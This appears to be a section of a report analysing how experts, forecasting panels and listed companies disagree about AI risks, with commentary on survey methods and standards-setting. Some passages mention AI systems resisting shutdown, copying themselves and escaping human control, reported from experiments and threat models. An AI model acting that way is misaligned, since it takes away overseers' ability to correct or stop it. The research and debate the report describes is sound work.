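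The gap of 0.3 between academics and industry on the first statement could easily be due to chance, but the gap of 1.7 between safety researchers and academics is unlikely to be. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme through which Field did the study, so the larger gap may partly reflect the views of people in that programme.

Field treats it as a point of consensus that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, because 77% of respondents agreed. But 43% agreed that people overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them must have agreed with both. They presumably think somebody should work on catastrophic risks even though others exaggerate them. Industry respondents were the most inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, but also the least inclined to call safety work a waste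 of time. There were only 14 of them, so this is only a hint, but engineers may value safety work for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, such as making a product reliable.

### Whether unfamiliarity explains low concern

Field suggests that scepticism about catastrophic risk may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it. The study asked respondents how well they knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The results show that 21% knew the term well or fairly well, a further group knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The study's abstract, however, says that only 21% had heard of it.

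People who knew AI safety terms tended to be more concerned. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were also less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

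Worry about losing control of AI could also lead people to read about it, and those who worry most may take jobs in the field, where they learn the vocabulary. The seven safety researchers alone could account for much of the correlation. Suppose, using invented scores, that they averaged 3.5 on Field's 0-to-4 familiarity scale and everyone else averaged 1 with a typical spread. The difference between the two groups would then produce a correlation of about −0.19, even if familiarity had no effect on anyone else's opinion.

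In an experiment within Field's survey, respondents read one of four texts, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology, including one on alignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI misuse. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments, because only 87 people got that far, or about 22 per text, and reading for less than five minutes is a poor substitute for knowing a field.

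Sceptics could also argue that the most concerned respondents worry because they know less about how real systems work, since those respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts such as Markov random fields. The correlations can't show which side is right. A much better test would be to teach the safety literature to randomly chosen sceptics for several weeks, and the study could also teach machine learning to safety researchers.

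Which explanation is correct matters for standards. If the problem is mostly unfamiliarity, a committee could reduce disagreement by explaining its terms and circulating a reading list. But if people have two different views of what AI is, they may keep disagreeing about whether an off switch is an adequate safeguard, however much they read.

### How concern has changed since 2016

In a 2016 survey, 47% of AI researchers said the field should give safety a higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% said so in a similar later survey. The later survey defined safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. A researcher worried about delivery robots falling down stairs and one worried about extinction could both give this answer, so the result doesn't show that the 68% agree on which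 dangers to work on.

AI Impacts has asked more directly about the worst outcomes. In both 2022 and 2023, a majority of respondents put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5% or more. Between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents, depending on the version of the question, put it at 10% or more. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the 2024 results, which its subtitle summarizes as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

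Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. This limits the survey's use to anyone writing a standard, because a safeguard has to address a particular mechanism. Katja Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether researchers consider existential risk a concern. Grace's point is also reasonable, since a survey can show that a worry is common without showing what to do about it.

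In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This result can't be compared directly with the earlier ones to measure a trend, because people can favour slowing down for many reasons, including jobs, misuse and loss of control.

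### Staff at frontier developers

In August and September 2025, a team that included Field interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that 20 of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) explains that an AI system good enough at AI development could design a more capable version of itself, which could design a still more capable one, and so on.

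The interviews' 20 out of 25 and the UCL survey's 3% differ widely but are compatible. The interviews were about automating AI research, so interviewees already had the subject in mind, and they could call several risks severe. The interviewees were also a small group of prominent researchers, speaking a year after the UCL survey.

In the interviews, academics were more sceptical than frontier researchers that automation would lead to explosive growth in AI capabilities, a difference between employers that the UCL survey could not detect. Frontier researchers may know more, because they see unreleased systems and internal results. They may also be more inclined to believe in fast progress, since people who expect it have more reason to join a frontier developer. The interviews can't distinguish between these explanations.

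Secrecy could make this disagreement harder to resolve. Of the 25 interviewees, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Academics and deployers on a standards committee would then have to judge the risks of systems that only the developers had seen.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the public statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned of "a real risk" that AI capabilities would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that competition makes it hard for any one company or country to slow down, and asked the US government to back international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines.

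Many people at rival companies signed the same text, but a safety threshold would be harder to agree on. The signers asked for the means to slow down without specifying when anyone should use them. The text also contains no probability and no ranking of risks, so someone who puts the chance of losing control at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign.

Some of the signatories gave very different reasons in their comments. Dawn Song of Meta pointed to AI agents that can find and exploit weaknesses in real software. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to automate AI research to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Laura Weidinger of Google was concerned about a race without assurances that the technology will serve the public interest.

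The number of signatures also can't show how common these views are. The statement gives no figure for employees who saw it and declined to sign, and at a company as large as Google, many thousands of staff may never have seen it. Some people may have shared the worry but not signed because they disagreed with the policy.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of AI leading to human extinction at 10% or more and called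 that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

These statements show that some people close to frontier development are seriously worried, but worried people have more reason to speak out than others do. Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press and express fear in private. If that is right, public statements understate the concern inside these companies. One former employee's account can't establish how many colleagues feel the same way. An anonymous survey of staff at several frontier developers would be a better way to find out.

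## What expert panels find when they rank risks or estimate probabilities

Large surveys reach thousands of researchers because they take little effort to answer. Expert panels involve a few hundred people, who put numbers on many risks, give reasons and, in a Delphi study, reconsider their answers. If people disagreed about AI risk mainly because they answered in haste or had different risks in mind, panelists should disagree much less than survey respondents.

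### The five most severe risks in the Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts in 37 countries for their Delphi study, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. The experts judged how much harm each risk would do by late 2030 in two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic):

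| Risk | Mean severity | Mean probability of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Dangerous capabilities are abilities, such as deception, weapons design or self-copying, that could cause mass harm if people misuse them, the system malfunctions or its goals conflict with human goals. Competitive dynamics are races in which developers or states release unsafe systems to stay ahead.

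The order among the five means very little, because only 0.05 points separate the first from the fifth. If every expert had moved five of their 100 percentage points down one level of severity when rating the top risk, it would have tied with the fifth.

Mean severity is also a poor guide to expected harm, because it treats each step on the scale as equal. "Substantial" harm means up to 99 casualties, "severe" harm up to a million deaths and "catastrophic" harm more than a million. In an invented example, one risk has a 50% chance of causing substantial harm and a 50% chance of causing severe harm. Another has a 75% chance of causing substantial harm and a 25% chance of causing catastrophic harm. Both have a mean severity of 3.5. But if the three levels mean 50, 100,000 and 2 million deaths, the expected deaths are about 50,000 for the first risk and 500,000 for the second.

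The probabilities of catastrophe separate the five risks more clearly, but they depend on how people respond to the risks. With pragmatic mitigations, meaning a modest effort by governments and companies, competitive dynamics falls to 7%, while dangerous capabilities and weapons and cyberattacks fall to 12% each. Environmental harm is also at 12%, and inequality and unemployment is at 11%. Competitive dynamics, which tied for first on severity, therefore looks less likely to end in catastrophe than environmental harm. That comparison is uncertain because only 34 experts claimed knowledge of environmental harm, and Saeri and colleagues concede that experts may have imagined quite different mitigations.

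### Why the catastrophe estimates are so high

The average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks under business as usual, and at least 5% for all 24 even with mitigations. These figures are high for a five-year period, partly because of the scoring rules. The scale published by MIT FutureTech, which ran the study, covers ten kinds of harm, from deaths to loss of privacy, and experts had to use the highest level that applied to any of them. A risk could therefore count as catastrophic without killing anyone, if it cost $100 billion or led to a total surveillance state.

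The question also did not specify whether to judge a single disaster or add up many smaller losses. One expert who rated false information wrote that scams already cost Australia alone about $10 billion a year, and judged worldwide losses to be well past the catastrophic level. If losses are added up this way, any harm that costs $20 billion a year becomes a catastrophe within five years. Another expert, who rated toxic content, thought a catastrophe would happen only if other things also went wrong, such as institutions collapsing.

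Saeri and colleagues, citing guidelines for dams, argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable and require action. That argument holds only if the 10% is close to a real probability, yet they warn that their figures summarise expert beliefs and aren't calibrated to how often things happen. Engineers can compare an estimate for a dam with the record of many existing dams, but nobody has a comparable record for catastrophes caused by AI.

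### Three votes each

The experts also picked up to three risks that concerned them most, this time from the whole list rather than only the risks they knew well. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (21.6% each). If every expert had picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by about 12.5% of them. The top risk was chosen about twice as often as that, but nearly three-quarters of the panel left it out.

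Votes were somewhat concentrated. The top five categories received at least 38% of all votes, while random voting would have given them little more than a fifth. The categories also make the panel look more divided than it is, because some of them overlap. Saeri and colleagues accept that an AI system that helps make a bioweapon could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Between 27% and 48% of experts chose at least one of those two, depending on how many chose both.

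Overreliance on AI came eighth in this vote but only twentieth for severity. People may worry about a harm that the severity scale measures poorly, or that they know mostly from the news. A committee choosing which risks to cover would get a different agenda from each method, even if it asked the same experts.

### Why experts agree more about who is responsible

The panel agreed much more closely on who should act. For nearly every risk, the median expert rated developers of general-purpose AI 4 or 5 out of 5 for responsibility, and gave governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) similar ratings on most risks. Members of the public affected by AI mostly got 2 or 3, although experts rated them and AI users the most vulnerable.

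Experts agreed more on developers' responsibility than on the top concerns partly because of how the questions were asked. An expert could call developers highly responsible for all 24 risks but could vote for only three top concerns. Another reason is that the same model can help with a cyberattack, write disinformation and give advice on weapons, so people who fear different things all have reason to hold its developer responsible.

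That agreement is weaker than it appears, though. Responsibility in this study combined an actor's duty to lead, its ability to help and its part in causing the harm. Two experts could both give a cloud provider a 3, one because it can help and the other because it contributes to the problem. The study's charts also mark a rating as agreed if it meets the 90% rule for consensus, without mentioning the 60% rule.

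Few of the experts who assigned responsibility to frontier developers worked for one. Of the 227 experts whose employer is recorded in the study's supplement, nine (4%) were at frontier AI companies and 156 were at universities and other research organisations. The supplement doesn't break down ratings by employer or discipline, so we can't tell whether those nine agreed with the others, and company documents are better evidence of developers' own priorities.

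Experts disagree more in their written comments on particular risks. One, writing from experience as a deployer, argued that deployers are primarily responsible for privacy because they decide what data a system receives and how long it is kept. Another thought it was "wrong-headed" to make model developers responsible for the security of whole systems. A third compared general-purpose AI to a knife, and argued that holding the maker responsible for discrimination would only produce blunt knives. A fourth blamed cloud providers, who can price a bias-checking tool so high that nobody downstream uses it. These experts would disagree about who should pay for a safeguard, even if all of them would call developers "highly responsible" overall.

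Experts also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy are to each risk. They rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable, and hotels, farms and factories as less so. The panel singled out fraud, security weaknesses and system failures for finance, and privacy, discrimination and overreliance for health care. The MIT AI Risk Repository concludes from these ratings that sectors face overlapping risks rather than unique ones. A bank and a hospital could then share much of a standard, although each would want its own risks tested first.

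### Forecasts from the LEAP panel

In the ninth wave of its regular LEAP panel, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) about catastrophic risks from AI. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters put the chance at 70% and the public at 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Fewer expected it to come from deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

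Superforecasters are usually less worried than experts. In a 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes, a group of 89 experts put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and a group of 80 superforecasters put it at 1%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Karger, who led the research, cautioned that nobody knows how to elicit good forecasts of very unlikely events. Superforecasters seem to find large accidents quite likely and extinction very unlikely, so which group is more pessimistic depends on the size of the harm.

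The institute also asked LEAP forecasters about a global catastrophe, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. It gave them two scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
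|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes this as roughly a fivefold increase, which fits the two later dates, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold. In written comments, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because governments and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen next, with some expecting smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

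These conditional forecasts show how much disagreement can come from a single assumption. Two experts could both accept the figures for 2100 but disagree about the chance of rapid progress, with one putting it at 10% and the other at 80%. If we ignore intermediate scenarios, the first should put the risk of catastrophe at 2.8% (0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2%) and the second at 8.4% (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2%). Their estimates differ threefold even though they agree on how dangerous any given kind of AI would be.

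### Spread of opinion and industry panellists

The institute's account of the ninth wave gives each group's median but not how much individual experts differed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers LEAP's earlier questions, which were put to 339 experts. Across those questions, about half of the total variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

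In a hypothetical panel, half the experts expect AI to do 20% of some kind of work by 2030, and the other half expect 40%. Each expert's forecast has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so the variance within each forecast is 10², or 100. The two camps are each 10 points from the overall average of 30%, so the variance between experts is also 100. If one camp completely persuaded the other, the panel's total variance would halve, but each expert would still be unsure by 10 points. A standards committee whose members all agreed would also still have to deal with their individual uncertainty.

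The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between the forecasts of people in industry, computer science, economics and policy in the first three waves. This fits the UCL survey, in which company and university researchers differed only slightly. But those three waves dealt mainly with AI progress and its effects, and the account of the ninth wave doesn't report industry answers separately. Only 20 of the 76 industry panellists worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so a distinct view among them might not show in the industry average.

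Murphy and colleagues found that the great majority of LEAP forecasts fell far short of the warnings from heads of AI labs about imminent superintelligence. Executives speak for their companies in public, but their views are a poor guide to what the wider industry thinks.

### Why the two panels' numbers are not comparable

The 21.5% from the Delphi study and the 62% and 0.08% from LEAP are answers to different questions, though a reader could quote any of them as the experts' estimate of an AI disaster.

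| | Delphi study | LEAP, harmful event | LEAP, global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to rights, truth or democracy | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Deaths of more than 10% of the world's population |
| Cause | One named risk at a time | Any AI-driven event | AI directly |
| Period | Five years to late 2030 | To the end of 2050 | To 2030, 2050 or 2100 |
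| Assumption | No new safeguards, or pragmatic ones | None about the speed of AI progress | Slow or rapid AI progress |
| Average used | Mean | Median | Median |

LEAP's catastrophe would kill a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people, which is hundreds of times the Delphi study's minimum death toll. A panel's average estimate also depends on whether it is a median or a mean. If nine experts put a risk at 1% and one puts it at 60%, the median is 1% and the mean is 6.9%.

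The two panels' estimates still differ when compared over similar periods. LEAP's experts gave a one in four chance that the harmful event, if it ever happens, will come by 2031. Multiplied by the 62%, that gives a chance of roughly 15%. The Delphi experts put 21% on catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks alone by late 2030, although their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher and their financial threshold was the same. Part of the gap must come from harms that the Delphi scale includes and LEAP leaves out, such as the collapse of democracy and perhaps losses that build up gradually. The Delphi panelists also work on AI risk and may well be more worried about it. The published figures don't show how much each difference contributes.

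### Empirical and normative disagreement

Some disagreements are empirical, about what is true or what will happen, and better evidence could settle them. Others are normative, about what people ought to do or what matters most, and can persist even when everyone agrees on the facts. Saeri and colleagues regard their panel's disagreement over who is vulnerable as largely empirical, and its disagreement over who is responsible as largely normative. More data wouldn't settle whether a cloud provider should be held responsible for harm that its customers' AI agents cause by interacting with one another, because that depends on how far back along the chain of causes blame should go.

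Disagreement about severity is harder to classify. Saeri and colleagues attribute much of it to missing evidence. Experts differed more over misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, which have few precedents, than over risks such as cybercrime, which has a long record. That part of the disagreement is empirical, although no one can run an experiment to settle it. But the severity scale also puts a million deaths on the same level as a permanent authoritarian takeover of the world, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. Experts who weigh those harms differently will give the same outcome different scores.

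An expert on unequal performance raised another problem. A formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function has overestimated it in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die waiting. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance wouldn't cover. Experts who agree on all the medical facts could still reach very different totals, depending on whether they count all the deaths that follow from using the formula or only the ones that a realistic alternative would have prevented.

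People who reason alike can also estimate risk differently because they disagree about what AI can do. In a biosecurity study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly risk of a deadly human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI had certain abilities. An expert who thinks AI already has those abilities and one who thinks it never will could give estimates that differ fivefold, even if they agree about everything else.

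Some disagreement among experts comes from how they define AI risk rather than from what they expect to happen. When LEAP's experts estimated how much of the world's catastrophic risk comes from AI, the median was 67% if AI progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. Those who gave high shares argued that AI is becoming part of nearly every route to catastrophe. Others treated the main non-AI causes of catastrophe as separate dangers. One expert could therefore count a war in which both sides use AI to choose targets as an AI catastrophe, while another counts it as an ordinary war.

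### What eight weeks of argument changed

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion would bring two opposed groups together. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement. The institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes eight weeks of reading, forecasting and debate online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

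The groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. "Existential catastrophe" meant either human extinction or a collapse in which the world's population stayed below a million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap between the two groups' forecasts narrowed from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimates. Many participants who changed their forecasts didn't attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well, since each side could summarise the other's case accurately.

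The participants then looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would shift people's views the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expects one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap. Near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, were weak cruxes.

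Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about the consequences. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is difficult, while the concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species had driven others extinct, as humans did with many large mammals.

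The two sides gave much closer estimates when asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years. The concerned group put the chance at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. The institute takes this as evidence that time horizons explain a good deal of the dispute. However, this question also covered a wider range of outcomes, including large falls in population and very low well-being, so it is unclear whether the longer period or the wider definition did more to narrow the gap.

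The sceptics also tended to distrust long theoretical arguments. One reader of the results suggested that this might not be a difference in temperament, because anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the past. Another replied that long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong, whoever makes them.

Twenty-two people can't represent the whole field, and the institute chose them because they disagreed. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, while everyone in the concerned group was a subject expert, many of them referred by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy. This makes it almost impossible to separate professional background from opinion. Stubbornness isn't unique to debates about AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars surveyed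 from other such projects said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

The project's findings are still somewhat encouraging for a standards committee, because people who put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.12% and at 20% can want the same test. Sceptics said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities, and concerned participants said that years without any would reassure them. Researchers have since reported experiments in which AI systems copied themselves or resisted shutdown, though these fall well short of showing that current systems could escape human control altogether. It would be useful to know whether the 11 sceptics have since changed their views.

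### Research priorities in the Singapore Consensus

Experts from different companies and countries can agree when the subject is research. In May 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the second Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for technical research on AI safety. They included academics and staff from government safety institutes, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. The organisers circulated a draft, took several rounds of comments and aimed to keep the points that participants broadly agreed on.

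The priorities fall into seven policy areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, sexual abuse images, harm to users' mental health, unreliable AI agents, models that anyone can download and modify, and loss of control over AI. Each area has a list of recommended research problems. For cyberattacks, these include developing harder tests of what models can do and finding faster ways to repair vulnerable software.

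This is partly agreement about risks. The contributors accept that all seven areas deserve money and attention, and they would be unlikely to support research on loss of control if they thought it was pure fantasy. The text also contains stark warnings, including one that a major AI-assisted biological attack may be possible within months or years.

But a person who put the chance at 0.12% could readily support that programme, because research is a modest response to a risk they doubt and the results might prove them right. The Singapore text doesn't rank the seven areas or give probabilities for them. It also emphasises work that rivals can share without losing much competitive advantage, so a company could endorse the list without giving up a product or delaying a release.

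The scope also made agreement easier. It excluded policy research, and none of the seven areas is devoted to the concentration of power or to races between developers, both of which the Delphi panel placed among its five most severe risks. At least ten people who contributed to the Singapore text, including Stephen Casper, one of its lead writers, are also named as authors or experts in the Delphi study. Some of them therefore worked on a text that presents a consensus and also served on a panel whose votes were scattered across 24 risks.

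A companion text on AI agents moves from research towards practice by setting out ten principles, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it. Developers with very different fears can accept both of these principles, but they would still have to decide how much access is too much and how quickly an agent must stop. The main text lists agreed risk thresholds among the research needs common to all seven areas, which suggests that the contributors don't yet have them.

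## Which risks companies acknowledge and which their developers work on

Researchers can tick a box in a survey with almost no effort, but lawyers usually review what a large company tells its investors, and a developer who spends a week on one risk has a week less for the others. Company documents and developers' choices are therefore a useful check on survey answers, although companies have their own reasons to mention some risks and leave out others.

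### What the largest companies write about AI risks

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined which AI risks 200 listed companies acknowledge in their public documents. The team, which also ran the Delphi study, chose the world's 100 largest companies by market value in December 2025 and another 100 at random from the next 900. It collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model picked out passages that acknowledged any of the 24 risks on the MIT list, and a human reviewer made the final decision on whether each company had acknowledged each risk.

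To count as acknowledging a risk, a company only had to recognise that the risk exists or is relevant, without describing any response. Even so, 32 of the 100 largest companies and about 65 of the 100 in the random sample acknowledged no AI risk. The random sample gives an estimate of 62% for the largest 1,000 companies (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%).

Among the 100 largest companies, the risks acknowledged most often were discrimination (41 companies), weapons and cyberattacks (35), fraud and scams (29), loss of privacy (26) and devaluation of human creativity (25). These five made up 53% of all acknowledgements.

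Some of these labels cover different worries. PepsiCo warned investors that generative AI could help criminals create new malware, and T-Mobile expects attackers to use AI to get around its defences. Google described a level of ability at which a model could fully automate cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations. All three count as acknowledging "weapons and cyberattacks", but PepsiCo and T-Mobile are worried about being attacked, while Google is considering whether its own product could carry out attacks. On a standards committee, all three might agree that a standard should cover cyberattacks but disagree about what it should require.

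"Devaluation of human creativity" is an even looser label, because it covers both a researcher's fear that illustrators will lose their livelihoods and a company's fear of a copyright claim. Apple, Disney, L'Oréal and Qualcomm wrote mainly about intellectual property, such as whether they would own what AI produces for them or infringe somebody else's copyright. Of the five examples Saeri and colleagues quote, only the one from the Japanese trading company Itochu is mainly about harm to creative workers, in this case performers whose voices AI imitates.

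### General-purpose developers and other companies

Thirteen of the 100 largest companies build general-purpose models. Eleven of them (85%) acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only two (15%), Google and IBM, acknowledged misalignment, the risk of AI acting in conflict with human goals or values. Discrimination was also the risk most often acknowledged by specialised developers (49%) and deployers (43%).

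These groups overlap heavily, because 96 of the 100 companies are deployers, including nearly all the general-purpose developers. Subtracting the 13 general-purpose developers from the totals gives a cleaner comparison:

| Risk acknowledged | 13 general-purpose developers | 87 other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 85% | 34% |
| Loss of privacy | 69% | 20% |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 69% | 7% |
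| Weapons and cyberattacks | 62% | 31% |
| Toxic content | 54% | 2% |
| Fraud and scams | 46% | 26% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 31% | 0% |
| Misalignment | 15% | 0% |
| Competitive dynamics | 0% | 0% |
| Power centralisation | 0% | 0% |

The general-purpose developers acknowledged about eight risks each, and the other companies acknowledged about two. Part of that gap may be due to how much each company publishes, since a company with a dozen documents about AI has more chances to mention a risk than one with only an annual report.

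General-purpose developers mention misalignment far less than discrimination, but the table shows that none of the other 87 companies mentions it at all. The same is true of dangerous capabilities. Developers' public lists therefore include the risks that deployers write about, plus a few others. Both groups already acknowledge several risks that a committee could start from, including discrimination, privacy, fraud and cyberattacks.

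The risks that deployers mention vary by industry. The 21 finance and insurance companies mentioned fraud most often (52%), followed by discrimination (48%). None of the 11 chemical and pharmaceutical companies mentioned fraud or cyberattacks using AI, but 64% mentioned discrimination and 45% mentioned the difficulty of explaining what a model does. The group that includes mining, oil, food and car companies averaged fewer than one risk per company.

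These differences partly match the Delphi panel's view of which sectors are vulnerable to which risks. For each extra point of vulnerability on the panel's five-point scale, a company was 7.4 percentage points more likely to acknowledge the risk. Some of this association may reflect how much technology companies write about AI, because the panel rated their sector extremely vulnerable to almost every risk. Where the panel rated a sector extremely vulnerable to a risk, companies in that sector still did not acknowledge it 77% of the time.

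### Where companies and experts part

Companies' lists of risks look very different from the experts' severity ratings. Of the five risks that the Delphi panel rated most severe, the largest 100 companies most often acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks (35%), followed by false information (16%) and dangerous capabilities (4%). None acknowledged competitive dynamics or power centralisation. Outside the top 100, the publisher Wolters Kluwer mentioned the race between developers, but it was writing about other companies, some of which "may be tempted to cut corners".

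Across 23 risks, the correlation between the experts' severity ratings and the share of companies acknowledging each risk was −0.16 (95% confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28). The true correlation could be moderately negative, weakly positive or absent. If companies wrote most about the risks that experts consider worst, we would expect a strong positive correlation, which this interval makes unlikely.

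The Delphi panel gave discrimination (39.4%) and misalignment (39.3%) almost the same chance of causing severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 without new safeguards. Yet 41 of the largest companies acknowledged discrimination as a risk and two acknowledged misalignment. Severity can't explain this gap, which probably comes largely from familiarity and legal exposure. Employers have long faced claims over biased hiring, and a company can easily describe how a model trained on old hiring decisions would repeat their bias, as the software company SAP does.

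Saeri and colleagues also found no apparent link between how responsible experts think a type of company is for a risk and whether such companies acknowledge it. This test is weak for general-purpose developers, because the panel rated their responsibility between 4.0 and 4.9 out of 5 for every risk, which leaves little variation to compare with acknowledgement. Still, most of these developers mentioned neither misalignment nor dangerous capabilities, though the panel rated their responsibility for both at 4.9.

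### Why silence is weak evidence of unconcern

A company can take a risk seriously without writing about it. Companies use annual reports to tell investors what might reduce their profits, so a bank has good reason to mention criminals who use AI to fake a customer's identity, but little reason to mention the concentration of power in society. An earlier study of American annual filings, which Saeri and colleagues summarise, found that companies wrote mainly about legal and competitive concerns. A company that described how its own product might cause mass harm could also attract criticism or give a future plaintiff something to quote in court.

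Saeri and colleagues left out model cards and other documents about single models because they wanted to study companies' overall approach. Developers often discuss dangerous abilities and misbehaviour in those documents, so the results probably understate what general-purpose developers have acknowledged.

The sample also leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, the companies most likely to discuss misalignment, because it was based on market value and they weren't listed on a stock exchange. The 13 general-purpose developers include Google, Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba, but also Apple, Samsung, Salesforce and China Mobile, which few people would call frontier developers. The 15% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the share of frontier developers that acknowledge misalignment.

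Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported doing something to reduce AI risks but only 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three described a safeguard without naming any danger it guards against. This is another sign that silence can mislead. The team also emailed companies to ask for corrections to its findings; 173 of its emails arrived, but only 16 companies replied.

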